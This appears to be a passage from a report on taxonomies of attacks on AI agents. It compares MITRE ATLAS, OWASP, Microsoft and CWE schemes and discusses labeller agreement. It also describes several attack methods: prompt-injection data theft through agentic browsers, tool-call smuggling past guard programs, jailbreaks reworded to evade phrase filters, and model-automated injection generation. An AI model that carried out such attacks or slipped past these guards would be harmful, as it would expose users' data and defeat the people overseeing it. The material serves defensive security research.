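Companies are more likely to come across three broader schemes. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which sorts attacks on AI by tactic (the attacker's aim at one stage) and technique (the method used to achieve it). It grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The August 2026 release contains case studies, including one of a data theft through Slack's AI assistant. An analyst can use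 ATLAS to describe an attack as a sequence of steps, from the planted text to the stolen data.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its current top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses these risks to label real incidents and records a reason for each label, so readers can challenge it. The Comet attack fits "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker's content redirects the agent's decisions. The false review also fits if the agent then books a rival business. If the agent only recommends the rival and the user makes the booking, "human-agent trust exploitation" fits better, since it covers people who act on deceptive output. The label therefore depends on who makes the booking, even though the attacker did the same thing in both cases.

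Microsoft's taxonomy lists ways an agent can fail. Microsoft (2026) announced version 2.0 in June, adding seven categories after a year of attacking deployed agents to find their weaknesses. Version 1.0 already included cross-domain prompt injection, which is a method, agent compromise, which is an outcome, and human-in-the-loop bypass, which is the failure of a safeguard. A single theft could involve all three. This overlap is acceptable in a checklist for designers, but a count of incidents by category would mix causes with effects.

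### What CVE and CWE identifiers record

Security teams also use two older systems, the CVE catalogue and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CVE number usually refers to a flaw in particular versions of a product. CWE is a taxonomy, and its numbers identify types of weakness that many products may share.

Some prompt injections are catalogued by both affected version and type of weakness. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a database page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows a record for a prompt injection in GitLab, a platform for hosting code. The record lists three ranges of affected versions and assigns CWE-1427, which covers software that fails to neutralise input when it builds a prompt. A customer can check whether its version is affected and install an update.

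Even CWE-1427, the CWE entry written for prompts, may not suit an attack like Brave's. According to the entry's guidance at CIRCL, the root cause may be a different weakness when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, as may happen in indirect prompt injection.

Many injections receive no CVE number because nobody can point to a defective version. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) argues that an agent's weakness may arise from the combination of its model, tools, credentials and approval settings. Each part may work as designed, but together they let the agent do more than its user intended. The paper contrasts this with faults in two coding tools, Claude Code and Zed, that received CVE numbers. One fault affected how the tool confirmed actions, and the other affected how it checked permissions. Both were in code around the model, and the vendors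 could release patched versions.

Vendors in the CVE programme normally assign the CVE numbers for their own products, which lets OpenAI withhold them from most flaws on its servers. Under an earlier revision of the programme's rules, assigners were not to accept or refuse a flaw solely because of the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI, and another authority could assign a number if the vendor declined. OpenAI's refusal therefore need not be final, although the number would be less useful to a customer with nothing to install.

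The CVE programme has been trying to clarify when flaws in AI products should receive CVE numbers, and minutes of its board describe a draft playbook on the question. The working group that wrote the playbook thought that most problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves. If so, a browser that gives an agent too much access would be a stronger case for a number than a model that follows instructions in hostile text.

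CWE can describe many agent failures, even those without CVE numbers. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) maps complaints about OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to 59 types of weakness. It makes 521 assignments, 329 from Reddit posts and 192 from GitHub issues. The Reddit posts often lacked technical detail, so the analysts gave them broader labels. Two reports of the same flaw could therefore get different CWE numbers. The study added a second taxonomy, designed for AI, for failures specific to agents.

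### Four tests of a taxonomy

A good taxonomy has classes that do not overlap, so each feature of an attack fits only one class. An attack can still receive several labels if it has several relevant features, and both Trail of Bits' scheme and PIAtlas allow for this. The 13-type scheme has overlapping classes, because a poisoned web page fits two of them.

A taxonomy should also cover the attacks within its scope. To test whether PIAtlas does, Damianakis and Psounis examined 1,488 categories from 44 other schemes. They placed 779 in at least one of their six classes and decided that the other 709 concerned something else, such as how the attack is delivered or what the attacker wants. They found none that needed a seventh class. This is useful evidence, but they were judging their own taxonomy and could have dismissed an awkward category as outside its scope.

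Labels should remain stable as new attacks appear so that analysts can compare one year with the next. PIAtlas requires a new class to have three independent sources, a mechanism that no existing class can express, and a distinct kind of defence. Schemes that change more readily, such as Microsoft's, can keep up with new products, but analysts who use them should record the version with each label.

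Finally, two analysts who apply the rules separately should reach the same labels. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement after correcting for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the analysts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each analyst uses each label. A kappa of 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance.

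Suppose that two analysts read 40 invented reports and decide whether private data entered the agent's context.

| | Analyst B: yes | Analyst B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: yes | 22 | 2 |
| Analyst A: no | 6 | 10 |

Analysts A and B agree on 32 of the 40 reports, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.80. A says yes in 60 per cent of cases and B in 70 per cent. By chance, both would say yes in 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 of cases and no in 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, so the expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.54. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, which is much lower than the observed agreement.

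The disagreements can be more informative than the score. If the six reports that only B marked "yes" all involved data the user asked the agent to read, the definition would need a rule for such data.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every case has the same label. If both analysts said yes to 38 of 40 reports and each said yes to a different one of the remaining two, they would agree on 95 per cent of the reports, but kappa would be slightly below zero. The injection label would cause this problem in Trail of Bits' scheme, because it applies to all seven attacks the company labelled.

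### Which schemes report agreement

Hossain and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for types of vulnerability, after a second reviewer independently coded 15 of the 85 papers. That is a high score from a small sample. They also refined their definitions after discussing the disagreements, so the score doesn't quite apply to the published definitions.

For PIAtlas, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 attack texts, and Damianakis labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels. Across 1,800 yes-or-no decisions about classes, the two agreed 97.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.95). They chose exactly the same set of classes for 87.3 per cent of the texts, but the same set of techniques for only 56 per cent, so the class labels are much more dependable than the technique labels. Damianakis was the only human labeller, and he had helped to write the labelling rules. The result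 therefore shows that a model can apply the rules much as he does, but it doesn't show that two people who had no part in writing them would agree.

Trail of Bits reports no test of whether different people classify the same attack the same way, and MITRE, OWASP and Microsoft do not appear to have published one for their lists. Trail of Bits could start by having two outside engineers each classify its seven attacks using its definitions. Seven cases are too few for a reliable kappa, a measure of agreement, but the engineers would probably disagree about the Instagram attack, and the company could use that disagreement to identify which definition to rewrite.

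## Whether threat taxonomies help defenders more than attackers

Even a taxonomy with reliable labels is useful only if defenders can act on them. Researchers who publish a new class of attack often argue that defenders can do so in four steps: group scattered reports under one name, look for a shared cause, design a defence against that cause, and measure how much of the class their defences and tests cover. Any of these steps can fail, and attackers may be able to follow some of them too.

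### Tool-call smuggling

In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) are unusually direct about why they published a new class of attack: "defenders cannot fix a class of failure they cannot name".

An agent acts by sending requests, known as tool calls, to other software. In many systems, a guard checks each call against a set of rules before a separate program, the executor, carries it out. Both read the same text, but the format leaves some details open, so they may interpret it differently. In tool-call smuggling, an attacker exploits this so that the guard approves a harmless request and the executor runs a harmful one. In one test, the executor cancelled another customer's flight reservation while the log recorded an approved cancellation of the user's own.

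Earlier security advisories treated similar flaws as separate bugs. In one case, the maintainers of a software kit for connecting agents to tools fixed a difference in how two programs read the same call by switching to another component. The new component misread a different detail until a later version corrected it. Each repair removed one difference but left the cause in place, which is that the two programs interpret the call separately.

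Engineers who test one component at a time won't find this cause, because each component works as documented. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz therefore gave identical inputs to many components and compared the results. In 43 of 55 pairs of deployed parsers, the programs that turn text into a request, the two parsers read at least one input differently.

The researchers sent nine private reports to eight projects. They published the class of attack without waiting for every repair, but they identified components with unresolved reports only by letter and left them out of the test software they released. They admit that a reader who knows a component may still recognise it from its behaviour.

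Their defence reads each call once, removes anything not in the tool's approved definition, and gives the result to both the guard and the executor. If the call has to cross a network, the guard seals it so that nobody can alter it on the way. None of 7,412 crafted inputs got past this defence, but in the main comparison only 361 of the inputs worked even with no defence. Strict checks against the tool's definition still let 352 through, and a guard that read the call once but forwarded the original text let through all 361. Their defence also blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls. However, the researchers were testing their own defence, and when the guard and the executor are separate products, the makers of both have to adopt it.

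The case is good evidence that finding a shared cause helps, but weaker evidence that defenders needed a new name for it. Web security specialists have used the term "request smuggling" for a similar flaw since at least 2005. Another team, working on the gap between what users approve and what agents do, had already proposed storing the approved action and running the stored copy. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz acknowledge that their remedy is much the same, so defenders could have found it without the new name. A shared name mainly helps people who later face the same problem find the earlier work.

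### Grouping scattered reports

New names can also add to the confusion. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks (2026) used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026, and reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks. One well-known method of generating jailbreaks appeared under 29 names in 376 papers, so anyone who searches for defences under one name will miss part of the literature. The team had to compile more than 50 groups of equivalent names by hand to merge the duplicates.

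Categories can also be too broad. The team sorted the attacks into 507 categories, 60 of which each contained at least ten different techniques. The largest contained 126 attacks that alter images. These attacks may have little else in common, and defenders can't expect one remedy to stop them all.

Language models could reduce the work of sorting attacks into a taxonomy. In *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs*, Niloy (2026) tested this on 999 attacks on the software supply chain, in which someone tampers with the components that developers download or the systems that build their programs. The taxonomy had five classes, including one for packages whose names imitate those of popular packages. OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the right class for 97.0 per cent of the attacks, compared with 82.3 per cent for the best simple classifier based on word frequencies.

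A correct label can save time because the classes call for different responses. If a package imitates another, defenders can ask the registry to remove it. After an attack on a build system, they need to replace any passwords and keys the system held. But Niloy tested only the labelling, and one person assigned the reference labels. The reported kappa of 1.00 compares that person's labels for 50 incidents with their own labels three days later, so it measures consistency, not agreement between people. Every incident also belonged to one of the five classes, so the study didn't test whether the model could recognise an attack that fitted none of them, which is the main difficulty with a new attack on an agent.

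Niloy concludes that the taxonomy in the prompt mattered more than the choice of model, but the experiment doesn't isolate the taxonomy's effect. According to the abstract, Mistral 7B, a smaller model, scored 65.7 per cent without the taxonomy, but according to the methods section, it received the same prompt as GPT-4. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the two models than about the taxonomy. A better test would give GPT-4 the same incidents with and without the class definitions.

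### One attack under two names

The name of an attack can influence which defence people try. Someone who sees the theft of data through a web page as prompt injection will probably try to detect the hostile text, while someone who sees it as a violation of the same-origin policy will ask how data from one website reached another. Wang and colleagues tested both approaches in June 2026.

Researchers ran five detectors on web pages with and without injected text, and none had both few missed attacks and few false alarms. WebSentinel, for example, missed at most 1 per cent of the hostile pages but flagged between 6 and 44 per cent of the clean ones, depending on the site. Such detectors also can't help when there is no hostile text to find. When the researchers embedded a page containing private data in a page from another site and asked the agent to summarise everything visible, it copied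 the private data to the outer site in every run.

SOPGuard, the team's own defence, tracks the data instead:

1. It labels everything the agent reads with the website it came from.
2. When the agent produces new text, SOPGuard asks the agent's model which labelled material the text draws on, and copies those labels to it.
3. Before the agent enters text into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin.
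4. If they differ, it stops the agent and asks the user for approval.

The team built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. Handwritten injections had succeeded in 3 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the pair of websites, but none succeeded with SOPGuard. Tasks took about 2 to 6 per cent longer, and the agent completed ordinary tasks about as often as before.

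The finding of zero violations depends partly on a definition, because the researchers don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it. A user who sees many such requests may start to approve them without reading them. SOPGuard also offers little protection against an attack that stays within one website, such as a false review that steers a shopping agent to another seller on the same site.

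It is hard to tell whether the same-origin label led to this defence. Wang and colleagues credit a workshop paper and a blog post with suggesting earlier that agentic browsers may bypass the same-origin policy. These are probably Roesner and Kohlbrenner's workshop paper and the January 2026 Trail of Bits post, which recommended extending the policy to agents. Given the dates, the label could have influenced the defence, but the policy is also an obvious starting point for anyone who studies browser security.

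The designs share more than the label. Wang and colleagues compared SOPGuard with a simpler rule, similar to the one Trail of Bits had proposed, that attached the label of every visited site to all new text. That rule was often wrong and would have caused many false alarms, so SOPGuard is designed to identify the sources of each piece of text. Whatever first gave them the idea, Wang and colleagues could refine a rule that browser makers already understood.

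A borrowed name can also mislead. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, but David C pointed out that the usual remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection.

### Counting what benchmarks cover

Defenders can use a taxonomy to check which classes of attack their tests leave out. Iyer and colleagues did this for public benchmarks, the standard sets of attacks that researchers use to compare models and defences. They sorted attacks by four aims and by six kinds of defence bypassed, which gives 24 combinations. They then read the documentation of HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo and marked each combination that at least one of the three benchmarks tests.

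The three benchmarks cover at most six combinations, or 25 per cent, and three further benchmarks added none. None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption, in which an attacker slows a system down or runs up its costs, although one published attack made a model generate 46 times as much text. They also don't test attacks on a model's internal workings, or indirect injections that make a model produce harmful content. A vendor that relies on these benchmarks has no results for such attacks, and researchers can see where a new benchmark would be most useful.

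The 25 per cent figure is less informative, partly because counting combinations gives a rare kind of attack as much weight as a common one. The covered combinations contain about 80 per cent of the 507 attack types, because benchmark designers and other researchers have concentrated on the same kinds of attack. Neither figure measures how thorough the tests are, since a benchmark can cover a combination by testing a single method.

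The audit has a labelling problem that matters for agentic browsers. The taxonomy contains no attack type that uses indirect injection to steal information, but the researchers credit InjecAgent and AgentDojo with testing that combination. They may have filed such thefts under hijacking in the taxonomy and under information theft in the audit. Brave's attack on Comet could reasonably go in either category. Two people who separately labelled 115 attacks for the study chose the same combination about 86 per cent of the time. That agreement is high enough to identify a whole category without tests, but a difference of one or two combinations between benchmarks may mean little.

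### When a class looks closed

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) examines how far a vendor's claim to have dealt with every risk on a published list can be trusted. It uses OWASP's list for language model applications, which is separate from OWASP's list for agents. The experiment used four small simulated services and 17 attacks covering five of the list's ten risks. The first service had no defences, the second had a filter for suspicious phrases, and the third had budget controls that limited answer length, model choice and request rate. The fourth had all of these defences and two more. The table shows how often the test software detected insecure behaviour.

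| OWASP risk | No defences | Phrase filter | Budget controls | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (here, tools open to anyone) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system's hidden instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros under budget controls are misleading. These controls don't look for jailbreaks or secrets, but the service accepted only five requests a second and rejected many of the attacks because the test software sent them too quickly. An attacker who sent them more slowly could have succeeded.

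The phrase filter's zeros are not reliable either. Its eight patterns matched phrases typical of the original attacks, but in a larger set it blocked only 4 of 20 jailbreaks. Maiorano then had a language model reword each jailbreak five times, and the filter blocked 5 of the 100 new versions. For attempts to extract the hidden instructions, it blocked 2 of 8 originals and none of 40 reworded versions.

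Maiorano also concludes that rewording an attack doesn't help it evade budget controls. The second test sent requests slowly enough to avoid the rate limit, and the budget controls blocked nothing before or after the rewording, so the result is no evidence either way. The conclusion is still plausible, because a spending limit doesn't depend on an attack's wording.

These were toy services, and real products will behave differently. But the experiment shows that a defence can stop every test attack in a class and still miss most of the others, which is a general weakness of measuring coverage by class. A vendor that claims coverage should therefore report how many attacks it tried, how much they varied, and how often they succeeded.

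### What attackers could gain

Attackers can use much of the same material. Iyer and colleagues released their taxonomy with records that link attacks to their source papers. They advise benchmark designers to choose a combination, select attack types within it, and write test cases based on the cited papers. An attacker could follow the same advice, and might start with the combinations that no benchmark tests. A vendor that uses only public benchmarks probably has weaker defences against those combinations, though some vendors may test them privately.

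Taxonomies may help attackers most when attacks are automated. An attacking model needs a goal and a way to measure its progress, and a precisely defined class of attack can supply both. Wang and colleagues defined a same-origin violation precisely enough to use it this way. One model wrote injections, another scored whether they had moved private data to the wrong website, and the first used the scores to revise its text. In one setting, this raised the success rate from 42 to 84 per cent. Maiorano's simpler experiment also used a model to vary attacks from each class, and it showed which variations a filter missed. Both experiments were meant to improve defences, and vendors can run similar ones before they release a product, but so can attackers who have access to the product.

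There is little direct evidence that attackers use taxonomies. The labels on the fraudulent page that Unit 42 found may have come from one, but nobody has shown that they did.

Supporters of publication often reply that skilled attackers already know the classes of attack. This is persuasive for a list that mostly reorganises public attacks, as PIAtlas does, but it does not apply to the less skilled attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". The reply also weakens the case for publishing. If experienced attackers learn nothing from a taxonomy, experienced defenders may not learn much either, and most of the benefit on both sides goes to less experienced people.

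A better reason to expect defenders to gain more is that they have to deal with every class of attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. A complete list therefore saves the defender more effort. In the earlier inequality, a taxonomy of public attacks probably raises *a* only slightly, but it shortens *T* only if vendors act on it. Defenders lose much of this advantage when researchers also publish which named products fail against which classes, because attackers then know where to start and the vendors could have learned the same thing from a private report.

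### Evidence from practice

MITRE ATT&CK, the older taxonomy on which ATLAS is modelled, catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques against ordinary computer systems. MITRE uses it to test commercial security products. Maiorano describes how MITRE runs realistic sequences of attacks against the products and scores what they detect. A shared catalogue makes it easier to compare products, but it can be too coarse for other purposes. Niloy built a separate taxonomy because ATT&CK treats supply chain compromise as one technique and does not distinguish the five classes in the study.

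Neither example shows that ATT&CK makes defenders more effective. None of the experiments described above compared people with and without a taxonomy. A controlled test could give two groups of security engineers the same unfamiliar reports, but give only one group a taxonomy. The researchers would measure how long each group took to find the causes and how many attacks its proposed defences stopped. They could run the same comparison with professional testers playing the attackers, to see which side gained more. This assessment doesn't cover research on how security teams use ATT&CK, existing controlled tests of taxonomies, or studies of attackers who consult taxonomies, and any of these could change it.

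### Known and predicted attacks

A taxonomy can include attacks that someone has carried out, predicted attacks that nobody has tried, or both. Of the 507 types in the taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues, 401 matched attacks in the papers they collected. They added the other 106 from the wider security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker might do.

One of these additions is injection through a calendar invitation. None of the collected papers mentioned it, but Zenity had reported such an attack on Comet in October 2025. When a type has no papers listed, the authors may simply not have searched where it was reported. Such a taxonomy would be more useful if it marked each type as either demonstrated in a named source or only predicted.

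Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz made their predictions more systematically. They identified six steps software takes to turn text into a tool call and looked at each step for a way two programs could disagree. They built attacks from four of the six disagreements. The other two are hypothetical so far, but they would become real attacks if a guard based its decision on the affected part of the call. Developers can check whether their guards do this before anyone builds an attack.

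When a taxonomy predicts a new attack, researchers can't justify publishing it by saying that attackers already know about it. The prediction may give attackers a new idea, but it also gives defenders a chance to act first, which they can't do with an attack already in use. Researchers have a good case for publishing a prediction if they can offer a defence with it and withhold the names of products that still need repairs. If they have no defence, they should first tell the vendors most likely to be affected and give them a fixed period to look for one. A taxonomy limited to attacks already public doesn't need this delay.
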